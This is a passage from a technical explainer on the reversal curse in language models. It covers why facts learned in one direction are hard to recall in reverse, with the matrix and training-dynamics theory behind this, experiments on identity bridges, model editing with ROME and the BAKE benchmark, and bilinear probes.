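|---|---|---|---|
| Even birth month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Later birth month of two people? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Remainder of the subject's score after division by five | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Luckier subject of two people? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| Difference between two subjects' scores | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

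The model could learn the simplest task without first writing the month, but it needed far more examples than a rule about 12 months should require. Its accuracy was 75.9% with 10,000 people in the fine-tuning data. It did barely better than chance on the questions about subjects, even though 50,000 people provide about 500 examples of each subject. Including written steps in half of the fine-tuning examples made little difference when the model later had to answer directly.

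More data helped with some of these tasks. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the experiment with a larger model, five million biographies, and questions about up to 2.5 million people. Accuracy reached 69.7% at comparing two subjects but remained at 1.2% for subtraction. They describe the comparison result as barely better than guessing, which understates the improvement over chance.

However, when the model answered directly with a subject's own score, it was right 91.7% of the time. Each score belongs to only one subject, so it works like another name for that subject. The stored fact could therefore affect the answer, but the model did poorly when it had to use the fact as an input to another operation.

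The reason may be that the layers run in a fixed order. Unless the model writes the subject out, the subject may become available too late for the layers that would have to work on it. Both probes in Part 3.1 read only the last layer, so they can't confirm this. The experiments do show that a probe's success is weak evidence that a model can reason with the information the probe reads.

The model sometimes had to write out other facts before it could recall the one requested, even when the question required no calculation. A model that could give a full birth date often failed when asked only for the year. The biographies always gave the month and day first, and the model seemed to need to write those before it could produce the year. Similarly, when the employer always came before its city in training, the model could name both in that order but did much worse when it had to start with the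 city.

### From the attributes back to the name

Part 3.2 also tested reverse queries, which gave the model some or all of a person's attributes and asked for their first name or full name. Unlike the celebrity experiment by Berglund and colleagues, this test included fine-tuning on such questions for half of the people, so unfamiliarity with the task did not cause the model's failures.

Accuracy on held-out people was still near zero, even when the question gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Neither mixing the questions into pretraining nor using larger models and 50 times as many people changed this. The rewording and shuffling that raised forward accuracy to 96.6% did not improve reverse accuracy, because they lead the model to store each fact on the person's name, where it can be retrieved only from that name.

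In one version of the biographies, every sentence began with the full name, so most mentions of the name came after at least one attribute. Allen-Zhu and Li found that reverse accuracy stayed near zero here too, probably because the model could copy the name from the first sentence instead of working it out from the attributes. Accuracy improved when they moved the first mention of the name to a later sentence or to the end of the biography. Reverse recall therefore depends on whether the model had to use the attributes to predict the name, not just on whether they came before it.

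Masked prediction, which lets a model use words on both sides of a gap, was not a simple fix for one-way recall, because models trained this way often failed to connect attributes with names even for forward queries.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 in 2023, though they could not control its training data. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. It did better with the Bible, where it could often find the preceding verse by writing out the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. Online text puts verse numbers both before and after the verses, so the model could have learned to recall a number from its verse as well as a verse from its number.

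## Why a stored link can be read in only one direction

The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained could produce a person's employer from the name, but not the name from all six attributes. A single matrix can behave in the same way. Let the vector *a* stand for Tom Cruise and *b* for Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Both vectors have length one and they are at right angles, so aᵀa = bᵀb = 1 and aᵀb = 0. The matrix W = b aᵀ then stores the fact that Cruise's mother is Pfeiffer:

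$$Wa = b\,(a^{\top}a) = b, \qquad Wb = b\,(a^{\top}b) = 0, \qquad W^{\top}b = a\,(b^{\top}b) = a.$$

If Cruise's vector *a* is (1, 0) and Pfeiffer's vector *b* is (0, 1), W has a 1 in the lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying Cruise's vector by W gives Pfeiffer's, but multiplying Pfeiffer's by W gives the zero vector, which favours no name over any other. The matrix still contains the link, because its transpose, Wᵀ, made by swapping its rows and columns, turns Pfeiffer's vector into Cruise's.

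A transformer cannot make this swap while it answers a question, because each layer multiplies its input by the weights as stored. Training uses the transpose to pass errors back through the layers, but text generation doesn't include that step. Someone with access to W could also search it name by name, as with the telephone directory.

The information may therefore still be in the weights when a reverse query fails. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one, but this is also compatible with the information being stored, because an output of zero gives every name the same score. Their result is evidence against a hidden reverse link that affects the model's predictions, but not against a forward link that contains the same information.

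A matrix can hold many such links. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), a study of image generators, explains that adding another product of this kind stores a new pair without disturbing the old ones if the new input vector is at right angles to all the earlier ones. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) notes that such matrices have attracted attention as a model of factual recall in language models. A real feed-forward block has two matrices with a nonlinear step between them, but its links also run in one direction. If the first matrix detects Cruise and the second writes Pfeiffer, Pfeiffer's vector won't trigger the detector for Cruise.

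The example is still simplified. A network could instead store a link by moving the two entities' vectors closer together, and closeness is the same in both directions. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) tested the transpose on trained models, using probes that describe each family relation as a matrix. The transpose of the "husband" matrix could identify wives only in models without the reversal curse. In models with it, the probes showed no consistent pattern. These matrices describe activations, so the result neither rules out nor confirms a one-way link in the weights.

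*Chiral Symmetry Breaking in Transformers* argues that the information needed to answer a reverse query is sometimes present in the model but hard to access through ordinary text generation. It adds a separate readout to make reverse queries easier. But a trained readout, like a probe, may have learned the reverse fact itself instead of reading it from the model.

### Why training does not add the reverse link

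A network could hold a second matrix, a bᵀ, for reverse queries. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains why next-token training doesn't create one. The paper's simplest model reads one token and predicts the next. Each token has a fixed random vector, with enough dimensions that any two vectors are nearly at right angles. In the notation used above, the score of token *y* after token *x* is yᵀWx, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

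One training step on "*a*, then *b*" changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,\Big(b - \sum_{v} P(v \mid a)\,v\Big)\,a^{\top},$$

where η is the size of the step and *v* runs over all tokens. The part in brackets raises the score of *b* and lowers the scores of the other tokens. Whatever is in the brackets, the change ends in aᵀ, so it has an effect only when the input resembles *a*. When the input is *b*, the product aᵀb is close to zero and the scores hardly move. Training therefore raises P(b | a) and leaves P(a | b) where it was. In a consistent set of probabilities, Bayes' rule would tie the two together, but nothing in this model enforces it.

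Seeing other pairs in both orders doesn't help. Zhu and colleagues trained the model on every pair but one in both orders, and on the last pair in one order only. Each update ends in the vector of its own input token, so none of the other pairs affects the missing reversal. They prove that, for sufficiently long vectors and small starting weights,

$$\frac{L_{\text{rev}}(t)}{L_{\text{rev}}(0)} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\varepsilon},$$

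where *L* is the training loss, *L*ᵣₑᵥ is the loss on the missing reversal, and *t* is training time. Longer vectors allow a smaller ε. If ε is 0.01, cutting the training loss to a thousandth of its starting value leaves the reverse loss at 93% or more of where it began. This fits the near-zero scores that Lampinen and colleagues found on their missing reversals.

Zhu and colleagues also analyse a one-layer transformer that reads an entity and a relation and predicts a second entity. The probability of a trained answer approaches one, while the probability of the correct answer to an unseen reversal never exceeds one divided by the vocabulary size. The proof assumes that all the weights start at zero, that each entity is a single token, and that the relation, which is the last token read, doesn't attend to itself.

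Under this last assumption, the model attends only to the entity token, so the relation has no influence on the prediction. The model can't distinguish "Pfeiffer's son is" from "Pfeiffer's mother is", and it couldn't learn from any amount of data that the two relations differ. The theorem therefore explains how a one-way lookup arises, but not whether a larger model could learn a rule about inverse relations. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* derives the same asymmetry for a version with no relation token.

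Zhu and colleagues then ran experiments on transformers with 12, 24 and 48 layers. In the main experiment, a 24-layer model learned 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but averaged over ten runs, it did no better on the 60 unseen reversals than a uniform guess over the vocabulary. The scores from the second entity to the first stayed close to zero, as the theory predicts.

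So the failure doesn't depend on having only one layer. But these models learned from a few hundred very short sequences, with a vocabulary of 800 tokens in the main experiment and never more than 2,000. If an entity appeared only as an answer in training, the model never had to predict anything from it. In ordinary text, Pfeiffer's name also begins sentences about other things, and those sentences train the model's response to her name even if they never mention her son.

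### Filling the missing block

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically that next-token training can create a reverse link under some conditions. Hanlin Zhu, the first author of the 2024 analysis, also co-wrote this paper. Both papers study a one-layer transformer, but in the later one the relation affects the prediction.

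Ma and colleagues fix the attention so that the model gives equal weight to the entity and the relation, and they give every entity its own coordinate. They also set the reverse relation's vector to the negative of the forward one, so the model doesn't have to learn that "wife" and "husband" are opposites. They justify this by citing similar regularities in word vectors, and treat it as something pretraining would supply.

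Suppose the forward facts run from wives, *a*, to husbands, *b*. The trainable weights multiply together into one matrix, with a column for each input and a row for each possible answer. Leaving aside an extra column for the relation, the matrix has four blocks:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \text{wife} \to \text{wife} & \text{husband} \to \text{wife} \\ \text{wife} \to \text{husband} & \text{husband} \to \text{husband} \end{pmatrix}$$

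If Alice's husband is Bob, the forward fact is an entry in the lower left block, in Alice's column and Bob's row. The reverse fact needs an entry in the upper right block, in Bob's column and Alice's row. If the wives and husbands are listed in the same order by couple, all the correct pairings lie on the diagonals of these blocks. The relation's column raises or lowers the scores of all the wives together, so it can make the model answer with a wife but can't determine which one.

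Ma and colleagues prove that training only on forward facts strengthens the diagonal of the lower left block but leaves the diagonal entries of the upper right block, which represent the correct pairs, equal to its other entries. Every wife therefore gets the same score when the question names Bob. They describe the upper right block as zero, but the theorem establishes only that equality.

Their remedy adds sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Lin, Chen and Xu had proposed this idea for two-step questions in *Identity Bridge*. These sentences contain nothing about who is married to whom, but to fit them the model needs positive diagonals in the upper left and lower right blocks, and this changes what it learns in the upper right.

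The reason lies in how training chooses among matrices that fit the data. When the matrix is a product of two trainable ones, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that favours matrices made from few independent patterns. A simplified version with one couple shows the effect. Keep one diagonal entry from each block, with *f* and *g* in the top row and *l* and *m* in the bottom row. The nuclear norm is

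$$\sqrt{f^2 + g^2 + l^2 + m^2 + 2\,|fm - gl|}.$$

The forward fact requires *l* to be at least 1. With forward facts alone, *f* and *m* can be zero, and the norm is 1 + |*g*|, which is smallest when *g*, the reverse link, is zero. The identity sentences require *f* and *m* to be at least 1 as well. If *l*, *f* and *m* all equal 1, the norm is about 2.24 when *g* is zero but only 2 when *g* is 1. Setting *g* to 1 makes the two rows identical, so one pattern describes the whole matrix. The full proof, which covers many couples and the relation, confirms that the reverse link becomes positive.

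This effect depends on training two matrices that are multiplied together. Zhu and colleagues instead analysed training on the combined matrix. In that setup, a sentence about Bob's own name would raise the score of "Bob" after "Bob" without favouring any wife's name. Whether next-token training produces a reverse link can therefore depend on how the network represents its weights and on training sentences that seem irrelevant.

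Ma and colleagues confirmed the predicted weights in a one-layer transformer with ten pairs. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a pretrained model with about one billion weights, on 100 couples with randomly matched names. Reverse accuracy was zero when they trained the model on forward facts alone and nearly 50% with their best recipe. A parent-child test gave similar results. Their abstract on the ICLR conference website gives the success rate as 40%.

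The plain identity sentences from the theory did not work on Llama. The model never learned the reversals, and when asked for Bob's wife it answered "Bob" about 60% of the time. The successful recipe used three kinds of question and answer:

- "The name of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Bob", repeated six times
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Alice"
- "The name of Bob is?" with the answer "Bob"

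The question about the wife of Alice's husband has an obvious answer, but it also trains the model to output "Alice" after a description of Bob. If the model represents "Alice's husband" in much the same way as "Bob", this example strengthens a link from Bob to Alice. Ma and colleagues offer a similar explanation: "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share a name, so the model infers that they share a wife. The experiment shows that a pretrained model can acquire a reverse link without reading a sentence that goes from Bob's name to Alice's, but not that the forward fact alone had given the model a usable reverse link.

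The method worked best on single-token entities, the kind the proof describes. Reverse accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training and, according to Ma and colleagues, favours a small nuclear norm.

### A missing rule or the order of the tokens

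Ma and colleagues built the opposition between the two relations into their theory. A model that has to learn it from text might fail on reverse queries because it doesn't know that a father's inverse is a son, or because it can't retrieve the names in the opposite order. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tried to separate these causes. (Yihua Zhu led this study and Hanlin Zhu the 2024 theory.)

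The researchers trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on short paragraphs about invented people. Each group of three people had one inverse pair of relations, such as father and son, one symmetric relation, such as friend, and three jobs. For most groups, the text stated every family relation and friendship in both directions. For another 500 groups, the researchers left out one direction, so a model might read that Adam is the father of Ben but not that Ben is the son of Adam. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about the complete groups only.

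The researchers tested whether the models had learned the inverse rule by putting a fact about new people in the prompt and having the model complete the inverse, as in "Adam is the father of Ben. Ben is the son of". With 12 layers and ten paragraphs per group, accuracy was near zero after training on 2,000 complete groups, 18% after 5,000 and 95% after 10,000. Accuracy also depended on variety, and was only 13.5% with 10,000 groups but one paragraph for each. A three-layer model could reach about 85%, while a one-layer model reached about 10%. When the prompt was a question instead, accuracy began to rise sharply only after 20,000 groups.

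These scores may overstate the models' understanding. The correct completion was always the other name in the prompt, so a model that copied that name would get every answer right even if it had not learned what "son" means. The researchers acknowledge that shallow matching could solve some of the questions.

The test of stored facts varied the order of the names and the relation word separately. If the training text says that Adam is the father of Ben, there are four possible questions:

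| Order of the names | With "father" | With "son" |
|---|---|---|
| Adam in the question, Ben as the answer | "Adam is the father of who?" | "Who is the son of Adam?" |
| Ben in the question, Adam as the answer | "Who is the father of Ben?" | "Ben is the son of who?" |

Accuracy was far lower when the question named Ben, whichever relation word it used. The same gap appeared with symmetric relations such as friendship, which have no second word to learn. Zhu, Liu and colleagues conclude that the failure comes mainly from token order, not a missing inverse rule.

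There is good evidence that order matters, but weaker evidence that the models had learned the rule. After training on 2,000 groups, the models could answer more than 95% of questions like "Who is the son of Adam?" from memory, but they almost always failed to complete an inverse about new people. They probably didn't need the rule to answer from memory. In the incomplete groups, each name came first in at most one sentence about another person, so a model could ignore the word "son" and answer with the name it had learned to produce after "Adam". The matrix W would produce the same pattern without encoding relations.

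Reverse recall of the stored facts peaked at around 50% with 2,000 groups. The researchers shuffled the sentences in each paragraph, so Ben's name sometimes came before Adam's, which may have trained the model somewhat to predict Adam from Ben.

The study also reports that training in both orders removed the gap for jobs, with almost identical accuracy on forward and reverse questions. But the example questions of both types give the person and ask for the job: "What is the job of Gregory Joel Henderson?" and "Gregory Joel Henderson's job is what?" Neither requires the model to recall the person from the job, so this comparison is weak evidence that two-way training fixes reverse recall.

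Most of the results come from single runs of small models on text made from templates. The researchers also continued training the pretrained GPT-2 small on the synthetic paragraphs. Its accuracy at completing inverses about new people rose from 38% after 30,000 groups to 99% after 50,000, so the sudden improvement isn't limited to models trained from scratch. They did not test GPT-2 small on reverse queries, so their conclusion about token order rests only on the models trained from scratch.

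## Editing a fact and checking its reverse

Ordinary training adjusts every weight in a network slightly, so it is hard to tell which changes store a new fact. Model editing instead changes a small set of weights to replace one fact. If a model stored "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" as a single record, editing that record should change both.

### From a name to an attribute

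Most editing methods rely on a description of the feed-forward block that Geva, Schuster and colleagues gave in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Leaving out constant terms, the block's two matrices, with a nonlinear function φ between them, compute

$$\text{feed-forward}(x) = \sum_i \varphi(k_i^{\top}x)\,v_i.$$

Each *k*ᵢ is a key, and φ(*k*ᵢᵀ*x*) measures how well the input matches it. The better the match, the more of the value *v*ᵢ the block adds to the running total. Geva and colleagues conjectured that a key responds to a pattern in the text so far, and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow. If so, every entry works in one direction, from what the model has read to what comes next. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same description and notes that a block typically has four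 times as many entries as each of the model's vectors has numbers.

Mor Geva and co-authors described the rest of the process in 2023. When a model reads the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the feed-forward blocks in its lower and middle layers add information about the city, such as its country and language, to the vector for "Paris". Meanwhile, information about the relation moves from the words "is the capital of" to the last position. In the upper layers, attention at that position extracts the attribute that fits the relation, and the model outputs "France".

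Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to find which activations matter most. They ran a model on a prompt, then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model could no longer identify the subject. They then copied an activation from the clean run into the noisy one and measured how much it helped:

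$$\text{tracing effect} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noisy subject, restored activation}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noisy subject}).$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. In practice, researchers restore the original activations of several neighbouring layers at once, because restoring just one layer often has too little effect. The tracing results drew attention to the feed-forward blocks of the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where the model has first processed the whole name.

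### One edit, step by step

Meng and colleagues used this result to build an editing method called ROME (rank-one model editing), which changes the second matrix of one feed-forward block. For example, the aim might be to make a model complete "Paris is the capital of" with "England".

ROME first finds the key for Paris by running the model on the name after random openings and averaging the input to the second matrix at the name's last token. It then searches for a value, a vector that makes the model answer "England" when substituted for the block's output at that token. A second term in the search penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Paris is a", so the model still treats Paris as a city.

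Finally, ROME changes the matrix *W* so that the key *k* produces the value *v*. For any key *k*′ that the block meets later, the edited matrix gives

$$\hat{W}k' = Wk' + (v - Wk)\,\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k'}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k},$$

where *C* summarises how existing keys vary together. If *k*′ is the key for Paris, the fraction equals one and the output is exactly *v*. If *k*′ has little in common with that key, the fraction is close to zero and the output hardly changes.

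The change to the matrix is a column multiplied by a row, the same form as the one-way link between Cruise and Pfeiffer. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this form to identify which layer someone has edited. In the prompt "The capital of England is", the key comes from "England", so an edit keyed to Paris should have almost no effect. The edited model should place Paris in England and still name London as England's capital.

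### How often the reverse follows

*Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduces BAKE, a benchmark that measures this. One part has 4,694 edits covering 25 relations whose reverse question has a single answer, as with capitals. The other has 3,184 edits covering 20 relations such as "written by". The researchers tested the reverse of these relations only with yes-or-no questions, because a prompt like "William Shakespeare has written" has many correct endings. They discarded any edit whose reverse the model already accepted, so every model started with a reverse score of zero.

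They edited four models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2 7B on the first part, as percentages of edits:

| Editing method | Forward prompt | Reworded forward prompt | Reverse question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97.72 | 91.37 | 0.21 | 8.18 |
| MEND | 91.10 | 70.27 | 0.48 | 9.81 |
| KN | 46.57 | 45.14 | 12.70 | 36.67 |
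| MEMIT | 99.85 | 96.92 | 0.14 | 30.10 |
| ROME | 99.70 | 94.74 | 0.26 | 40.78 |
| BIRD | 99.90 | 94.76 | 0.28 | 42.72 |

MEND uses a second network to compute the change, KN alters individual feed-forward entries, and MEMIT spreads a ROME-style edit over several layers. Ma, Gu and colleagues propose a new method, BIRD.

A forward edit counted as a success if the new answer became more probable than the old one. The reverse test used the same rule, so "Paris" had to overtake "London" after "The capital of England is". London starts well ahead, so this test could miss a weak reverse link. But such a link should still narrow the average gap between the two answers, which the benchmark also records. In LLaMA-2, the old reverse answer was on average 34.00 percentage points more probable than the new one before editing, and 33.86 points more probable after ROME. The gap narrowed a little more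 in GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, from 19.58 to 16.54 points.

KN's higher reverse scores probably reflect damage to the model. In GPT-J, KN scored 41% on reverse questions but only 39% on the forward edits. The model's average preference for the old answer shrank by 82% to 84% on forward, reverse and unrelated questions. An edit that flattens probabilities everywhere will make some new answers more likely than the old ones, even if the model hasn't learned the new fact.

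The yes-or-no scores should also be interpreted with caution. A question such as "Whether the capital of England is Paris?" contains the name Paris, so it can activate the edited entry and let the model check the forward link. That may explain why ROME did so much better here than on open questions. However, before editing, LLaMA-2 always gave "no" a higher probability than "yes" by an average of only 0.32 percentage points, so even a slight disturbance could reverse the order.

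BIRD is designed to build the inverse into the edit. It assumes that adding the relation's vector to the subject's gives the object's, and that adding the inverse relation's vector to the object's gives the subject's. It adds both conditions to ROME's search for a value. In LLaMA-2, this raised the yes-or-no score by about two points and left the score on open reverse questions almost unchanged. In GPT-2 XL, the open score fell from 3.44% to 2.91%. This is probably because BIRD changes only the value. The key still comes from the subject, so the matrix gains no entry that "England" could activate.

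*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) concerns models that fill in masked tokens in any order. It notes that even in these models, an update fitted to one key can fail on the reverse query, so it proposes installing keys from both sides of a statement. This resembles training on both versions of a sentence, since it supplies the second link separately.

### Editing models that can infer the reverse

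ROME's formula predicts a one-way edit whatever model it edits, so BAKE reveals little about how models differ. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Dong-Kyum Kim and colleagues kept the editing method fixed and varied the model. They trained 12-layer transformers with about 206 million parameters from scratch on 1,000 invented families.

Each family had ten members who shared a middle and last name, and eight relations connected them: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. For 500 families, the training text gave all 36 facts per family. For the other 500, it left out the 12 that stated who was whose father or mother, and the researchers tested the models on those. A model might be trained on "Curtis Scott Wall daughter Brenda Scott Wall" and then have to complete "Brenda Scott Wall father".

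Kim and colleagues trained 27 models, using three random starting points at each of nine strengths of weight decay. All learned the training facts perfectly. Every model with weight decay below 1.0 did badly on the missing facts. At higher settings, some models still failed while others were almost perfect. The researchers chose one model that scored below 40% and one that scored above 98% for close study.

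This test is easier than the one with invented celebrities. The shared surname narrows the answer to ten people, only three of whom are fathers, so a model that picked one of the family's fathers at random would be right a third of the time. The training text also listed each family's facts in 1,000 shuffled orders, so Brenda's name often came before her father's, though never in a sentence that called him her father. Even so, a score above 98% requires the model to connect each child with the right parent.

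### A matrix that works from both ends

The researchers then tested what form the relations took in the models' activations. They took a vector for each person from the last token of the name and fitted a matrix *M* for each relation. For a subject *s* and an object *o*, the score

$$f(s,o) = s^{\top}M\,o$$

should be one if the statement is true and zero if it is false. This is a bilinear structure, meaning that the score depends on both vectors together and is linear in each. They fitted the matrices on 125 families and tested them on another 125.

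In the model that could infer the missing facts, the bilinear probe's accuracy rose sharply in layers 6 to 9 and peaked above 95%, compared with 33% for picking at random among the three possible people in a family. Two simpler probes did poorly. One, which treated a relation as a fixed step from one vector to another, worked only for husbands and wives. In the model with the reversal curse, all the probes had low accuracy.

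A bilinear score has an obvious attraction for reverse queries. A single number equals its own transpose, so

$$s^{\top}M\,o = o^{\top}M^{\top}s.$$

If *M* pairs Emily with her husband Curtis, then *M*ᵀ pairs Curtis with his wife Emily, so one matrix describes the marriage in both directions. But the success of the transposed "husband" matrix in identifying wives adds little to the evidence from the probe's accuracy, because the table of wives is the table of husbands with its rows and columns swapped. Given the same vectors and the same penalty on large weights, fitting the two tables must produce matrices that are transposes of each other.

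Multiplying matrices is a more demanding test because fitting each matrix does not guarantee that their product will be correct. A father is the husband of a mother, so the product of the "husband" and "mother" matrices should identify fathers. It did so with high accuracy in the successful model, again in layers 6 to 9, but not in the other model.

The probe is given both people and scores the pair, whereas the model has to produce the second name itself. Kim and colleagues suggest that attention heads might do this, since attention compares pairs of tokens through a similar product, but they did not test the idea.

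### How edits spread through a family

For the editing experiment, the researchers took 50 married couples per model from the families with complete data. They fine-tuned the model to name a different family member as the wife's husband, changing only the output matrix of one feed-forward block. They repeated this for each of the 12 layers. Then they asked the model for the new husband's wife, the children's father and the new husband's children.

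Both kinds of model learned the new husband almost perfectly. In models without the reversal curse, the change generally spread to the related facts and left unrelated facts largely intact. In models with the curse, it almost never spread. Across models, the bilinear probe's best accuracy accounted for nearly all the variation in how well edits spread (R² = 0.939).

Before the edit, the two kinds of model answered the relevant questions equally well, because the training text for these couples stated both "husband" and "wife" and every model had learned both. Their answers alone couldn't show whether a model had one record of the marriage or two. The edit revealed the difference, because in the models with the curse, changing one answer left the other unchanged. This agrees with what Coda-Forno and colleagues inferred from probes, that a model can answer in both directions from separate entries.

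It is less clear whether the bilinear structure causes edits to spread. Kim and colleagues call it foundational, but they didn't add it to models that lacked it or remove it from models that had it. Some other change during training could have produced both the structure and the consistent edits. The high R² is weaker evidence if the models fall into two groups, one good at everything and one bad at everything, because any property that differed between the groups would then correlate with the spread of edits. A stronger test would disrupt the activation directions the probe uses and check whether the model gets reverse answers wrong while still getting forward answers right.

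Shared family names could also help an edit affect the reverse question. An edit made on Emily Scott Wall's name has to affect a prompt that contains only her new husband's name, and both names include "Scott Wall", whereas Paris and England have no such overlap. This can't be the whole explanation, because the names overlapped just as much in the models where edits failed to spread.

The experiment also doesn't establish that pretrained models have this structure. Kim and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and think it unlikely that a large model stores everything in one form. The LLaMA and GPT models tested on BAKE behaved more like Kim and colleagues' models with the curse, but nobody in either study fitted bilinear matrices to the LLaMA and GPT models, and the studies used different editing methods.

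### Where a fact is and where an edit works

In the family models, edits made in layers 1 to 4 spread best, below the layers where the bilinear structure was clearest. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to come before the structure forms. But researchers had already found in pretrained models that the best place to change a fact can differ from the place where they find it.

Meng and colleagues had taken successful editing as confirmation of their tracing results. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where the tracing effects were largest. Those results were averages over many facts, and Hase and colleagues checked whether the match held for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J could complete correctly. ROME and MEMIT edit this model within layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

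The edits worked anyway. ROME's average score for installing a new answer was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit at layer 6 (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

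With scores so close to the maximum, tracing had little variation left to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident in it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving more for tracing to explain. But tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, and that was in an artificial task that, like tracing itself, used a noisy version of the subject's name.

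Their explanation is that information builds up over many layers, so a strong edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and some do. Causal tracing identifies which activations carry the information during a run, whereas editing shows where changing the weights alters the answer. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm where the model stored the original fact. They tested only GPT-J and the smaller GPT-2 XL, and caution that larger models may differ.

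Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, question whether most facts have a fixed location. They studied individual feed-forward entries, often called knowledge neurons, in GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-3 8B. For each fact, they worded the same question in several ways and located the entries that contributed most to each answer. They calculated the share of all these entries that appeared for more than one wording.

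In LLaMA-3 8B, 77% of facts fell below the study's cut-off for consistency under all three locating methods, compared with 55% in LLaMA-2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the cut-off, but overlap was low even among facts that met it. In LLaMA-3 8B, those facts shared only 16% to 19% of their entries on average.

Errors in locating the entries could produce some of this inconsistency, so Chen and colleagues also erased the located entries. On a scale from zero to one, erasing the entries for one wording of an inconsistent fact scored 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts in the same model, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. The entries for inconsistent facts therefore seemed to be tied more to the wording of the question than to the fact. Attention helped to select them, since weakening the strongest attention links for a wording reduced the activity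 of its entries but hardly affected other entries.

ROME's edits, by contrast, carried over to about 95% of reworded prompts in LLaMA-2. The two results are compatible because ROME writes a new entry keyed to the subject's name, and a rewording that keeps the name still activates it. The new fact may therefore be stored more tidily than the old one was. A reverse query leaves out the subject's name, so it lacks the key to the new entry.

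### Overwriting a record and erasing it

This limits what we can learn from the failures on BAKE. Suppose LLaMA-2 had stored a single two-way record linking London and England. ROME wouldn't need to change that record. It would add an entry keyed to Paris strong enough to override the old answer, and the model would still use the original record to answer a question about England. The result would be the same if the model had stored two separate links. A failed reverse query after a ROME edit therefore shows that the inserted link is one-way, but not how the model had stored the fact that the edit replaced.

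An edit that spreads is stronger evidence than one that doesn't. If changing Emily's husband also makes the model name Emily as the new husband's wife, both answers must depend on some of the weights that changed, since general damage would be unlikely to produce her name. A failure to spread is also more informative in the family experiment than on BAKE. Kim and colleagues used the same procedure at every layer of both kinds of model, so the difference in results must come from the models.

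For a pretrained model, erasing a fact would be a more direct test than overwriting it. If one record supplied both directions, removing it should make both answers fail, with no new entry to complicate the result. Chen and colleagues came close to this test, but after erasing facts they checked other wordings of the same question, not its reverse. Erasing the entries for all the wordings of an inconsistent fact also raised LLaMA-3 8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 105%. With that much damage, the model could lose the reverse answer even if the two directions didn't share a record.

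## Training models to predict text in every order

ROME's edits work in only one direction because only one entity's name activates the new entry. Next-token training creates the same kind of one-way link for every fact a model learns, so several groups have tried changing the training. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) traces the reversal curse to the order in which a model learns to predict a text's tokens, and argues that training on every order should largely remove the curse.

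### Two ways to split one probability

A factorization splits the probability of a text into a sequence of predictions. A text of two tokens has two factorizations, and in probability theory they are always equal:

$$p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2).$$

Suppose one text in a thousand reads "Cruise Pfeiffer" and neither name appears anywhere else. The probability that a text starts with "Cruise" is 0.001, and "Pfeiffer" always follows. The probability that a text ends with "Pfeiffer" is also 0.001, so "Cruise" must always come before it.

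Next-token training trains a network to estimate only the two quantities on the left. The loss contains no term for p(x₁ | x₂), so a network could predict Pfeiffer perfectly from Cruise and still give Cruise a one-in-a-million chance of coming before Pfeiffer. Kitouni and colleagues call this mismatch the factorization curse. Ordinary training covers only one of the more than 3.6 million orders in which the tokens of a ten-token text could be predicted.

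On this view, the problem is wider than inverse relations. The researchers point out that a model could memorise a database of soccer players that lists each name before the player's statistics, and still invent players when asked for the names of players who meet certain criteria.

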